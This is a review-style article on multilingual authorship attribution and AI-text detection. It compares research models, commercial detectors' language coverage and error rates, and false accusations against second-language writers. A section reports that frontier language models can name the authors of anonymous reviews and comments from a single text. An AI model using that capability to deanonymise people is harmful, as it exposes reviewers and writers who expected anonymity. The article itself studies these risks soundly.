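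The method can match texts by the same writer on unrelated subjects. Given a shopper's English Amazon review of shoes, it ranked the same shopper's review of a shower curtain first out of about 12,000. Both reviews attach a hyphen to the end of a word, as in "It hangs great- you". The method failed completely on another shopper, who had reviewed a hunting platform in excited capitals and a children's book in calm prose.

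### How much pooling languages helps

The multilingual model beat models trained on one language in 21 of 22 languages, by an average of 4.85 percentage points. The table compares it with two models built on the same XLM-RoBERTa base, one trained only on the test language and the other only on English.

| Test language | Training authors in that language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on 36 languages |
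|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 76,019 | 55.5% | 43.8% | 55.5% |
| Japanese | 14,882 | 52.5% | 45.2% | 51.8% |
| Greek | 5,585 | 59.3% | 59.5% | 64.3% |
| Serbian | 5,477 | 63.2% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Kazakh | 1,716 | 43.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Georgian | 1,486 | 56.8% | 67.1% | 72.7% |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because finding the right author is easier in languages with fewer candidates. Eight random guesses would include the right author 4.5% of the time among 176 Georgian candidates and 0.1% of the time among 8,944 French ones.

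The gains are largest for languages with the fewest authors, and most of the benefit seems to come from the number of authors in the training data. The English-only model was trained on 4.2 million authors and no labelled Kazakh, yet it beat the model trained on Kazakh. For Georgian, English alone accounts for about 10 of the 16 points gained. This fits an English study by Habib and colleagues, in which a pretrained language model beat simpler methods on large collections but did no better than counts of short word sequences on small ones.

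For languages with many authors, the choice of base model matters more than pooling languages. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, the multilingual version beat the single-language one in only three of the 22 languages. In 14 languages, a single-language Llama beat the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. Llama did badly on Georgian and Malayalam, partly because its tokeniser cut those texts into more than five times as many pieces as XLM-RoBERTa's did. There is therefore good reason to pool languages when working with 1,500 Georgian authors, but little reason to do so with 50,000 French ones.

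The model also worked on languages with no labelled training data. For Urdu, it found the right author among 724 candidates 52.6% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the English-only model. For Telugu, the figures were 49.3% and 41.1%. The tests did not include Albanian.

All the non-English texts come from Wikipedia, which could inflate these scores. Editors normally sign their comments on talk pages, and the paper does not mention removing signatures. Kim and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia articles in small languages include duplicates and pages written by bots. Two formulaic pages by one bot would be easy to match, but matching them would not show that a model can recognize human style.

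Each author in the dataset wrote in only one language, so the results don't show whether the model could match a Kazakh text with a Russian one by the same bilingual writer. The Million Authors Corpus, another 2025 collection built from Wikipedia, is meant for testing authorship verification across languages.

### The same model on verification and machine text

On PAN's old verification data, the multilingual model had an overall AUC of 0.63, the best of the six models compared but too weak to settle whether one person wrote two documents. Its AUC ranged from 0.81 on the Dutch pairs of 2014 to 0.40 on those of 2015. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to score pairs by one author as less similar than pairs by two authors. This can happen if the contest's organisers choose pairs whose subject or genre is misleading. Four of the five other models also scored below 0.5 on the 2015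 Dutch pairs.

Kim and colleagues then tried to detect AI-written text in the 11 languages of the first version of MULTITuDE. They fed the model's lists of numbers into a simple classifier and reported an average accuracy of 89.9%, again the highest of the six models. They conclude that the model "generalize[s] well even to machine writing".

That conclusion is too strong, because always answering "machine" is right about 89% of the time on MULTITuDE. If the team used the whole test set, its classifier did barely better than that overall. It did no better on Arabic (87.0%) or on Catalan, Chinese, Dutch and Ukrainian (88.7% to 88.9%). It improved most on English (93.3%), German (91.6%), Spanish (91.5%) and Russian (91.4%), and three of those four are the languages for which MULTITuDE has training data. An AUC or a false positive rate would have shown whether the classifier could recognise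 human writing in the other languages.

### Naming a person from a single text

Attribution software normally needs samples of each candidate's writing. The strongest language models can now identify authors without them, because they were trained on a great deal of many people's work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text and simply asked them to name its author, without web access, a candidate list or writing samples.

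Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

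Accuracy depends heavily on how much a person has published. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the subreddit over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none. On the ICML reviews, the team had the model rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and none of the reviews by people whose names it rated 0.

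Subject matter helps language models identify authors. Given only five keywords about a new research paper, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of its authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract and 76% with the full text, though the test covered just 34 papers.

The paper tested languages other than English, but apparently not for naming people. Its human texts are peer reviews, research papers, short stories and Reddit comments. The other languages appear in its tests on AI text:

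- For identifying the company behind an AI text, it covers opinion pieces in seven languages besides English.
- For deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text, its 24 datasets include one of web pages in 24 languages.

But the team left out all non-English human texts when it measured false positives, because some might be machine translations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the remaining 9,687 English texts.

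The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how often the models flagged the 2,002 texts that the team left out. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 99.7% of all 11,689 human texts, so it made about 35 errors. Only one was in the English set, so the model flagged about 34 of the 2,002, or 1.7%. The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gives about 5%, against 0.1% on the English set. These rates are upper limits for false accusations, since some of the texts may be machine translations and others are English texts of doubtful origin. Even so, a false positive rate of one in ten thousand applies only to English.

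It's unclear how well models could identify people who write in smaller languages. The familiarity results suggest that a model would struggle with most of them, because it has seen less of their writing. It could still identify a prolific columnist who writes in Albanian or Urdu. A fair test would use columns published after the model's release, because the existing Albanian and Urdu collections came from the web and may already be in its training data.

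A writer's first language can also help identify them when they write in English. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the author of a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, and its explanation included "faintly non-native syntax" among the clues.

### Naming the language model behind a text

Language models are easier to tell apart than people, at least when there are only a few models and examples of each are available. La Cava and colleagues used news articles in 18 languages, with equal numbers written by human journalists and by each of seven language models, so random guessing scores 0.125. The table shows the scores after training on all 18 languages.

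| Classifier | F1 over 18 languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.93 |
| mdok, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with extra protection against disguised text | 0.93 |
| OTBDetector, XLM-RoBERTa trained to separate generators | 0.90 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained on English only, fine-tuned | 0.75 |
| Nine statistical scores combined | 0.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.23 |
| Binoculars | 0.16 |

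Statistical detectors do poorly here because each reduces a text to one number measuring how predictable it is, and two generators can easily produce equally predictable text. Combining nine such numbers doubled Fast-DetectGPT's score but still left it far behind the fine-tuned models.

English was one of the hardest languages for attribution. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.65 on it and 0.93 on Slovak. La Cava and colleagues suggest that all the generators write fluent English, so their styles converge. RoBERTa's results support this. It was pretrained only on English, yet it scored 0.72 on English and 0.85 on Slovak, so the Slovak texts probably contain obvious quirks that differ between generators. The generators are old, and newer ones that write better Slovak may lack those quirks.

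The classifiers mostly failed on social media posts, a different kind of text from the articles they were trained on. On MultiSocial, mdok fell from 0.93 to 0.20 and OTBDetector from 0.90 to 0.24. Some of the drop may be because MultiSocial includes posts by Gemini, which wrote none of the training articles. On posts in Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Estonian, which were also new to the classifiers, mdok scored between 0.09 and 0.11, slightly below random guessing.

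### Training on one language

La Cava and colleagues also trained the classifiers on one language at a time and tested them on all 18. The best overall F1 was 0.68 after training on Russian, 0.56 on Spanish and 0.43 on English, the language most researchers would choose by default. A mixture of the three with the same total number of texts gave 0.72.

Russian words change their endings to show their role in a sentence, while English relies more on word order. La Cava and colleagues suggest that, because of this difference, a classifier trained on Russian has to learn deeper linguistic signals, which carry over to other languages, while one trained on English might learn superficial patterns.

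However, the overall average favours Russian because eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, so results for each language family are a better guide. The table gives the highest F1 among six classifiers, so every figure is slightly inflated.

| Test languages | Trained on English | Spanish | Russian | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic (3) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Romance (3) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
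| Slavic, Latin script (5) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Slavic, Cyrillic script (3) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hungarian | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Greek | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

La Cava and colleagues point out that Russian alone gave the best result in six of the eight groups. This partly answers the objection, because Hungarian, Greek, Arabic and Chinese aren't Slavic. It doesn't show that Russian is the best choice for non-Slavic languages in general, because those six groups include none of the six Germanic and Romance languages.

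For each training language, the classifier with the best overall score averages 0.58 after training on Russian, 0.56 on Spanish and 0.44 on English across the ten non-Slavic test languages. The share of Slavic languages in the test set therefore explains most of Russian's lead over Spanish but not its lead over English. The Spanish average includes a test on Spanish itself, and without that test Russian leads Spanish by 0.57 to 0.52.

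### Do word endings explain it?

The study repeated the experiment with the seven other Slavic languages, and its overall scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.69. La Cava and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but these figures come from the same 18 test languages and have the same bias. On the nine test languages that are neither Slavic nor Spanish, the picture is different:

| Training language | F1 on nine other languages |
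|---|---|
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian | 0.56 |
| Polish | 0.53 |
| Czech | 0.53 |
| Bulgarian | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.52 |
| Slovak | 0.51 |
| Slovenian | 0.49 |
| Croatian | 0.48 |

Spanish scores in the middle of the Slavic languages. Croatian, Slovenian and Slovak nouns change their endings for case much as Russian nouns do, yet training on any of the three was no better than training on Spanish. Bulgarian is an even better test because it has lost nearly all its noun cases. Its overall score of 0.68 equals Russian's and is higher than Croatian's 0.60. Word endings therefore seem a poor explanation for the differences, at least among Slavic languages.

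English is the real exception, perhaps more because of the generators than because of grammar. If these old models wrote smooth English and clumsy text in most other languages, training on English would not have exposed a classifier to the clumsiness that identifies each model in those languages, as training on Russian or Spanish would. Training on Hungarian, Greek or Dutch would help to separate the two explanations. Hungarian has even more cases than Russian, and Dutch has few word endings, so if training on Dutch also beat training on English by a wide margin, grammar would be an unlikely cause.

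Classifiers transferred better across scripts than across language families. Those trained on Russian, in Cyrillic, reached 0.77 on the five Slavic languages in Latin script but only 0.49 on Greek. This transfer depends on multilingual pretraining. The English-pretrained RoBERTa, after training on Russian, scored 0.43 on Russian and less than 0.10 on every language in Latin script. A multilingual classifier trained on Russian might therefore work on Serbian in either alphabet, but Serbian was not among the 18 languages tested.

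### Human articles attributed to machines

An F1 averaged over eight authors does not show how often human text is attributed to a model, which is the error that matters most to a human writer. La Cava and colleagues observe that human text is among the easiest to attribute. This is true when the training data includes the test language, but often false otherwise.

The study reports a separate F1 for the texts of each author. If every text in a group is human, the "human" label can't be wrong when the classifier uses it, so precision is 1. The F1 then depends only on the share *r* of human texts that the classifier recognises:

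F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r), so r = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

When trained on English, mdok has an F1 of 0.56 on human texts over all languages, which implies that it recognized 39% of human articles as human and attributed the other 61% to a language model. The false positive rates below come from the same calculation.

| mdok trained on | All 18 languages | German | Czech | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 92% | 4% | 99% |
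| Russian | 33% | 96% | 8% | 100% |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 15% | 25% | 4% | 87% |
| All 18 languages | 4% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The English-trained classifier would wrongly label nearly all of a Berlin newspaper's human-written articles as AI-written, but few of a Prague newspaper's. German is much closer to English than Czech is, so a language's closeness to English does not predict whether its writers will be falsely accused. Something about the formatting or source of the German articles may lead the classifiers to label them as machine-written, just as a peculiarity of the Croatian training texts may have affected the results for Slovenian.

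These false positives also don't show up in the headline scores. The Russian-trained mdok had a respectable F1 of 0.73 on German even though it failed to recognize 96% of the human articles, because it identified the seven generators well. Anyone who wants to know whether a person wrote a text should check the score for the "human" class separately, or use a detector built for that question.

### When the list of generators is out of date

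All these classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they would get any article wrong if it came from a language model other than the seven on the list. In practice, such a list always lacks the newest models.

Desai and colleagues asked language models to identify the source of English stories, news and opinion pieces without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were written by 34 recent language models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of texts by the other eight companies' models. It named the exact version for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

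Some of the mistakes may reflect how companies train their models. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which could pass on Claude's style. Models are harder to tell apart in any language when one is built from the other or trained on its output. La Cava's seven generators included Llama and Vicuna, a further-trained version of Llama, and classifiers trained on English often had trouble with both when the articles were in another language.

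## Commercial detectors, translation and people who write English as a second language

Companies that sell AI detectors to schools and publishers keep most of their training and test data private, so anyone checking a text in Albanian, Serbian or Urdu has to rely on what the companies publish, mainly lists of supported languages and self-reported error rates.

### Which languages the companies support

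Turnitin's AI detector started with English. It added Spanish in September 2024 and Japanese in April 2025, according to the release notes (*AI writing detection model*). Turnitin announced support for Arabic in August 2026 (Turnitin, 2026), and by October the supported languages also included Dutch, German and Turkish. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports that the detector returns no result for any other language.

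In September 2026 GPTZero listed 24 languages. Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector* also lists 24, and Copyleaks' *AI Detection Supported Languages* lists 30, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

| Supported by | Languages |
|---|---|
| All four | Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Japanese, Spanish |
| Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram | Chinese, Czech, French, Greek, Italian, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
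| Copyleaks, Pangram, Turnitin | Turkish |
| Copyleaks, GPTZero | Bulgarian, Croatian |
| Copyleaks, Pangram | Hindi, Hungarian, Swedish |
| Copyleaks only | Bengali, Hebrew, Norwegian, Serbian, Thai |
| GPTZero only | Bahasa (probably Indonesian), Catalan, Slovak, Slovenian |
| Pangram only | Persian, Urdu |

None of the four lists Albanian. Only Copyleaks lists Serbian, and only Pangram lists Urdu.

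A language on the list may still have weak coverage. At release, Turnitin's Spanish detector was trained to recognise text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its Japanese detector covered only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Turnitin updated the Spanish detector in May 2026, but the notes list no update to the Japanese one. The Arabic detector is for Modern Standard Arabic (Dimashki, *AI writing detection*), so it may not suit text in a dialect.

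A detector may also score text in a language it doesn't list as supported. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) write in *Pangram 3.1* that Pangram's detector can work on unlisted languages because its underlying language model generalises. An Albanian text might therefore get a score without any published error rate for Albanian.

The Kazakh study suggests how badly detectors can perform, although it tested free tools trained on English rather than commercial detectors. One flagged 81.4% of human passages, and another flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. A third flagged nothing, whether written by a human or a machine.

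### The accuracy they publish

GPTZero and Pangram publish error rates by language. The table combines figures from Thomas's post on GPTZero's site, *What is the best AI detector for multilingual detection?*, with those on Pangram's product page. "Flagged" is the share of human texts labelled as AI, and "missed" is the share of AI texts the detector failed to catch. A dash means the page gives no figure.

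| Language | GPTZero, flagged | GPTZero, missed | Pangram, flagged | Pangram, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Bahasa | 0.3% | 0.22% | — | — |
| Bulgarian | 0.08% | 2.03% | — | — |
| Catalan | 0.01% | 0.40% | — | — |
| Chinese | 0.6% | 0% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| Croatian | 0.2% | 0.59% | — | — |
| Czech | 0.1% | 3.6% | — | — |
| Dutch | 1% | 0.7% | — | — |
| French | 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
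| German | 0.3% | 1.71% | 0.00% | 0.32% |
| Greek | 0.4% | 2.1% | — | — |
| Hindi | — | — | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| Korean | 0.1% | 0.21% | — | — |
| Persian | — | — | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Polish | 0.1% | 1.44% | — | — |
| Portuguese | 0% | 1.11% | — | — |
| Romanian | 0% | 1.2% | — | — |
| Russian | 0.1% | 1.2% | — | — |
| Slovak | 0.08% | 3.21% | — | — |
| Slovenian | 0.1% | 1.54% | — | — |
| Spanish | 0% | 1.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
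| Ukrainian | 0% | 4% | — | — |
| Vietnamese | 0.1% | 0.12% | — | — |

GPTZero supports Italian and Japanese but gives no figures for them. Thomas also claims a false positive rate below 0.5%, but the Chinese and Dutch figures are higher. The Catalan figure of 0.01% looks like a mistake. One error would round to 0.01% only if the benchmark had at least 6,700 human texts in Catalan, and it has 33,800 documents of all kinds across 21 languages.

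Copyleaks publishes no accuracy by language on its list of supported languages. Its *AI Content Detector FAQs* claim more than 98% accuracy for each generator as of May 2025, but on English text. When GPTZero tested its competitors on 2,300 documents from its own benchmark, Copyleaks caught 61% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the human ones. GPTZero had an interest in the result and chose the documents, so these figures only suggest that Copyleaks' English accuracy may not carry over to other languages, including Serbian.

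Pangram's published figures changed a lot between versions. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) reports the company's results for the version released in July 2026, which missed 0.34% of AI texts in English, 0.89% in Spanish, 1.78% in French, 3.17% in Persian and 5.32% in Urdu. Pangram's product page says an earlier version missed none in Spanish, French or Persian. The newer version is unlikely to be worse, so Pangram probably gave it a harder test.

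Pangram 4's false positive rate was zero in most languages and highest in Ukrainian, at 0.036%. If that holds for Urdu, Pangram is far less likely to wrongly flag Urdu writers' work than the mDeBERTa detector that Ammar and colleagues trained, which flagged one in seven human-written chunks. The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. In an earlier test, Pangram flagged none of 2,000 pieces of Arabic student writing but 0.58% of 29,000 Arabic how-to articles.

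### Independent tests

Outside researchers mostly confirm that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing, but they find that the detectors miss more AI text than the companies report. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4 in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates how much of the web is AI-written. Pangram 4 wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. However, it caught just 70.8% of AI texts in languages other than English, while Pangram reports 98.8% across 18 languages. Different generators or kinds of text may explain part of the gap. The team also tested Binoculars, which caught 15% of the non-English AI texts.

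Desai and colleagues ran a later version, Pangram 4.1, on the texts they used to test language models. It flagged none of the human-written English texts and caught 96.7% of the texts written entirely by AI. It correctly identified 99.9% of all human-written texts, including the non-English ones, so by the same calculation as for the language models, it wrongly flagged roughly 0.6% of those outside the English set.

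### Translating a text into English first

Detectors work best in English, but translating an Albanian essay with Google Translate before checking it can mislead a lecturer. The English wording comes from the translator rather than the student, and translators, like chatbots, tend to produce predictable words. Translation also removes the student's spelling and much of their grammar, which are evidence that a person wrote the essay, and it may remove traces of a chatbot too.

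*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) tested how well detectors recognize human writing after machine translation. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and one in another language (Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish). None of the texts had been online. The researchers translated the non-English texts into English with DeepL or Google Translate and ran both sets through 14 tools. The tools were right in 118 of 126 checks on the original English texts (94%) and 87 of 126 on the translations (69%). An answer counted as right only if the tool rated the text at least 80% likely to be human-written.

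Much of the drop came from detectors being less confident that a text was human-written, rather than labelling it AI-written. Check For AI got all nine English texts right and none of the translations, but its published scores imply that it rated seven translations "low risk" instead of "very low risk", one medium and one high. More worryingly, GPTZero flagged six of the nine translations, and three of the nine English texts, as possibly including parts written by AI. Turnitin got all 18 texts right.

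The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used tools from spring 2023 and only nine texts in each group. The translated texts were not versions of the English ones, so some of the difference may come from differences in content.

A newer company test suggests that at least one detector now rarely flags translated human writing as AI-written. Emi and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 wrongly flagged one of 600 academic texts translated with Google Translate (0.17%), compared with 0.03% of untranslated English texts. They do not name the source languages.

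The lecturer would still learn little about the Albanian essay. Pangram classes translation as light AI assistance, so a "lightly AI-assisted" label on the English version could reflect the lecturer's own use of Google Translate. Pangram also trains its detector to recognise AI text that someone has translated to hide its origin, and reports a score of 99.99% on one such text. That single score doesn't show how often the detector would catch a chatbot's Albanian essay after translation into English.

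### People who write English as a second language

English is the common language of science, so detectors check the writing of many people who use it as a second language. If a detector's examples of human writing come mainly from native speakers, it may be more likely to mislabel an English paper by a doctoral student in Tirana as AI-written.

In a 2023 study, Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, while their accuracy on the American essays was nearly perfect. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. The study is also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

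Those 18 had much lower perplexity than the others, so the team suspected that the detectors penalise writers with a limited range of expression. To test this, they had ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might use, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. This meant that in 2023 a second-language writer could lower the risk of a false accusation by using AI. When the team simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

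The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as in first language, which weakens the comparison. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its detector treated the two groups significantly differently only on texts under 300 words, which is below its minimum length.

Detectors have also changed. Pangram 3.1 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, but the essays have been public since 2023, and Emi and colleagues themselves warn that developers can easily train on a public benchmark. A study from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is better evidence because its papers were new. As Kharisma describes it, the study included 40 long papers by graduate students writing in their second language, and Pangram, Turnitin and Copyleaks flagged none of them. With only 40 papers, the true false positive rate could be as high as 7.5%.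 Turnitin failed to catch any of the fully AI-written papers, so its lack of false positives is little evidence that it can tell human writing from AI writing.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, comparing each one before and after a native speaker edited it for a professional service. Only the English differs between the two versions, so the study avoids comparing different groups of people. The table gives the false positive rates of eight of the paper's 13 detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

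| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-Rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

If non-native phrasing caused the false alarms, editing should have reduced them. It did for MAGE, a trained classifier, but it made Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flag more manuscripts. RoBERTa flagged over 93% of both the original and edited versions, so its errors probably come from something else, such as academic prose in general or a badly placed cut-off. However, the editing was fairly light. It shortened the average sentence only from 24.4 words to 23.5, and a manuscript can keep a non-native structure after someone has corrected its grammar.

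The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether native speakers would have fared better. It also didn't test any commercial detectors. It does show that results for second-language writers vary greatly between detectors. Other recent findings are also mixed. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues that found a penalty for non-native writers of English, and another by Al Ali and colleagues that repeated the test in Czech and found no systematic bias.

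### When AI only polishes the language

Many second-language writers ask a chatbot to correct their English, so the ideas are their own but some of the wording comes from the chatbot. Companies have started to give such text its own label, much as Wu and colleagues did in DetectRL-X. Pangram 3.1 has four labels, from human-written to fully AI-generated. Grammar fixes and updated phrasing count as light assistance, and a change of tone or structure counts as moderate. But Pangram can label a person's text fully AI-generated if AI has heavily rewritten it. A scientist who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a clumsy paragraph could therefore get the same label as someone who asks it to write one from scratch.

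Pangram reports that this has become rare. According to Kharisma, Pangram 4 labelled 0.01% of student texts as fully AI-generated after Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini had polished them, down from 0.18% for an earlier version. The 0.01% figure doesn't include texts given an intermediate label, which a suspicious teacher might also hold against a student.

The intermediate labels are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" labels were included. Polishing with AI is most likely to produce a "mixed" label, so it is hard to tell a writer who says that a chatbot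 only fixed the grammar from one who used no AI.

Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with different shares of AI text through Turnitin and found that it may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use (Times Higher Education, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026). Since 2024 Turnitin has hidden scores between 1% and 19% to avoid false accusations.

Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show whose ideas a text contains. When Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on texts that people had written using ideas from AI, it correctly labelled 96% of them as human prose. They did not score it on AI prose containing human ideas. A detector will therefore usually label a chatbot's argument as human if a student puts it into their own words, but it may flag a scientist's original argument if a chatbot has reworded it.

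### Detectors in schools

The case for detectors in schools is strongest for long essays in English. The Decoder reports Pangram's claim that its fourth version wrongly flags one human document in 24,000 and catches 99.66% of AI texts. At those rates, if 5% of essays were AI-written, a university would get about 1,300 correct flags for every false one.

A teacher without a detector has to rely on a hunch, which can be biased and usually has an unknown error rate. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. One professor whom Kharisma quotes uses a detector only after gathering other evidence, as a "last chance at exoneration", and drops the case if the detector labels the text human. With this approach, a false positive can't start a case, but it can still make a weak one look stronger.

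The first argument against checking student work with detectors is that students submit so much of it that even rare errors add up. Kharisma quotes an academic who estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work during a four-year degree. If a university checked them all with a detector that wrongly flags one text in 10,000, 5% to 10% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once. Even at Pangram's rate of one in 24,000, 2% to 4% would be, or several hundred people at a university of 20,000.

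Weaker detectors wrongly flag far more human writing. In the Kazakh study, a free detector called Fakespot flagged 25.5% of human passages as AI-written. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of those it flagged would be human-written.

A flag is also hard to contest because an AI detector gives only a score, with no copied source for the teacher or student to check, as a plagiarism checker can provide. Detectors can also disagree completely. Turnitin scored an essay by Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, as 100% AI, but when Newby ran it through other detectors, they gave 0%. A court sided with Newby, according to the Dutch-language article *AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector* ("AI detection isn't watertight, yet the industry is booming"). The ruling was based on the university's failure to follow its own disciplinary procedure and allow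 a fair appeal, so it didn't settle which detector was right.

Detectors' accuracy also changes as new language models appear, often within a single semester, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky. Turnitin tells teachers not to punish a student based on its score alone.

The arguments for using detectors depend on low error rates that researchers have measured mainly in English. A school could check a Serbian essay with Copyleaks, but Copyleaks publishes no error rate for Serbian. No detector is advertised as supporting Albanian. If the school checks only work written in English, all the false accusations will fall on the students who wrote it.

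## How to test a detector in another language

A university or newspaper that wants to rely on a detector in a language it hasn't been tested in, such as Albanian, has to run its own test. Earlier studies can serve as models for most of the steps. The table compares seven of these studies, two on human authorship and five on AI-written text.

| Study | Languages | Human texts | Generators | Split | Test size | False positive rate |
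|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misini and colleagues | Albanian | Newspaper columns, scanned books | None | Ten-fold, probably with pieces of one book on both sides | 15,918 texts, each tested once | Does not apply |
| Škorić and colleagues | Serbian and 6 others | Novels from 1840 to 1920 | None | No matches within the same novel | 305 chunks in Serbian | Does not apply |
| Ammar and colleagues | Urdu | Literature, news, Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini, Kimi | Chunks, apparently shuffled | 767 chunks | Not given, but 14.6% by calculation |
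| Macko and Kopal | 7 Central European | News, social media posts | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 6 others | Taken over from two older datasets | 1,000 texts per language | Cut-off set to 5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 major languages | Six kinds, all from before 2022 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max | Two thirds training, one third test | A third of 3.46 million texts | Cut-off set to 1% on training texts |
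| *IndicDetect* | Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | News, reviews, journals, verse; only the Tamil limited to before 2022 | GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Near-duplicates removed across sets | 500 texts per test | Not given |
| *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* | Kazakh | Wikipedia, news, web pages, student reports, all from before ChatGPT | 9, two of them adapted to Kazakh | By topic | 1,530 human and 1,716 machine texts | Given, with a margin of error |

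All seven studies use published writing, so none tests a detector on coursework as students hand it in. In the five detection studies, models wrote about the same subjects as the human authors. The studies differ most in how they kept related texts from appearing in both the training and test data, and in whether a reader can find out how many human writers the detector flagged. The Kazakh study, by Mansur Ozaman, comes closest to a complete test.

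### Collecting human writing

A university in Tirana that wants to check essays in Albanian first has to decide whether to test the detector on standard Albanian or Gheg, and on text with or without the letters "ë" and "ç". An error rate measured on one written form may not hold for another. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a fine-tuned detector caught 99% of machine texts in Cyrillic but none in Latin letters, and the rate returned to 99% when Ozaman converted the Latin texts back to Cyrillic.

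A speaker of the language should read a sample of the collection, because software that sorts web pages by language makes many mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues found that half of one "Bosnian" collection was Serbian. They also cite a classifier that had a median F1 of 98% on benchmark texts but produced web collections in which, for the median language, only 5% of the texts were in that language.

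The texts should also predate ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of crawlable web pages and 17% of those without any English. If 17% of the Albanian pages the university collected today contained AI text and it counted them all as human, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 17%. The date printed on a page is weak proof of its age, since a site can rewrite an old article and keep the date. Ozaman used a copy of Wikipedia from May 2022 and pages that a web archive had saved before ChatGPT's release.

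Old text may have been in the training data of a statistical detector's scoring model, which would make the text more predictable to the model and raise the measured false positive rate. A few hundred essays that students write under supervision would be a useful check, although collecting them takes time and usually needs ethics approval.

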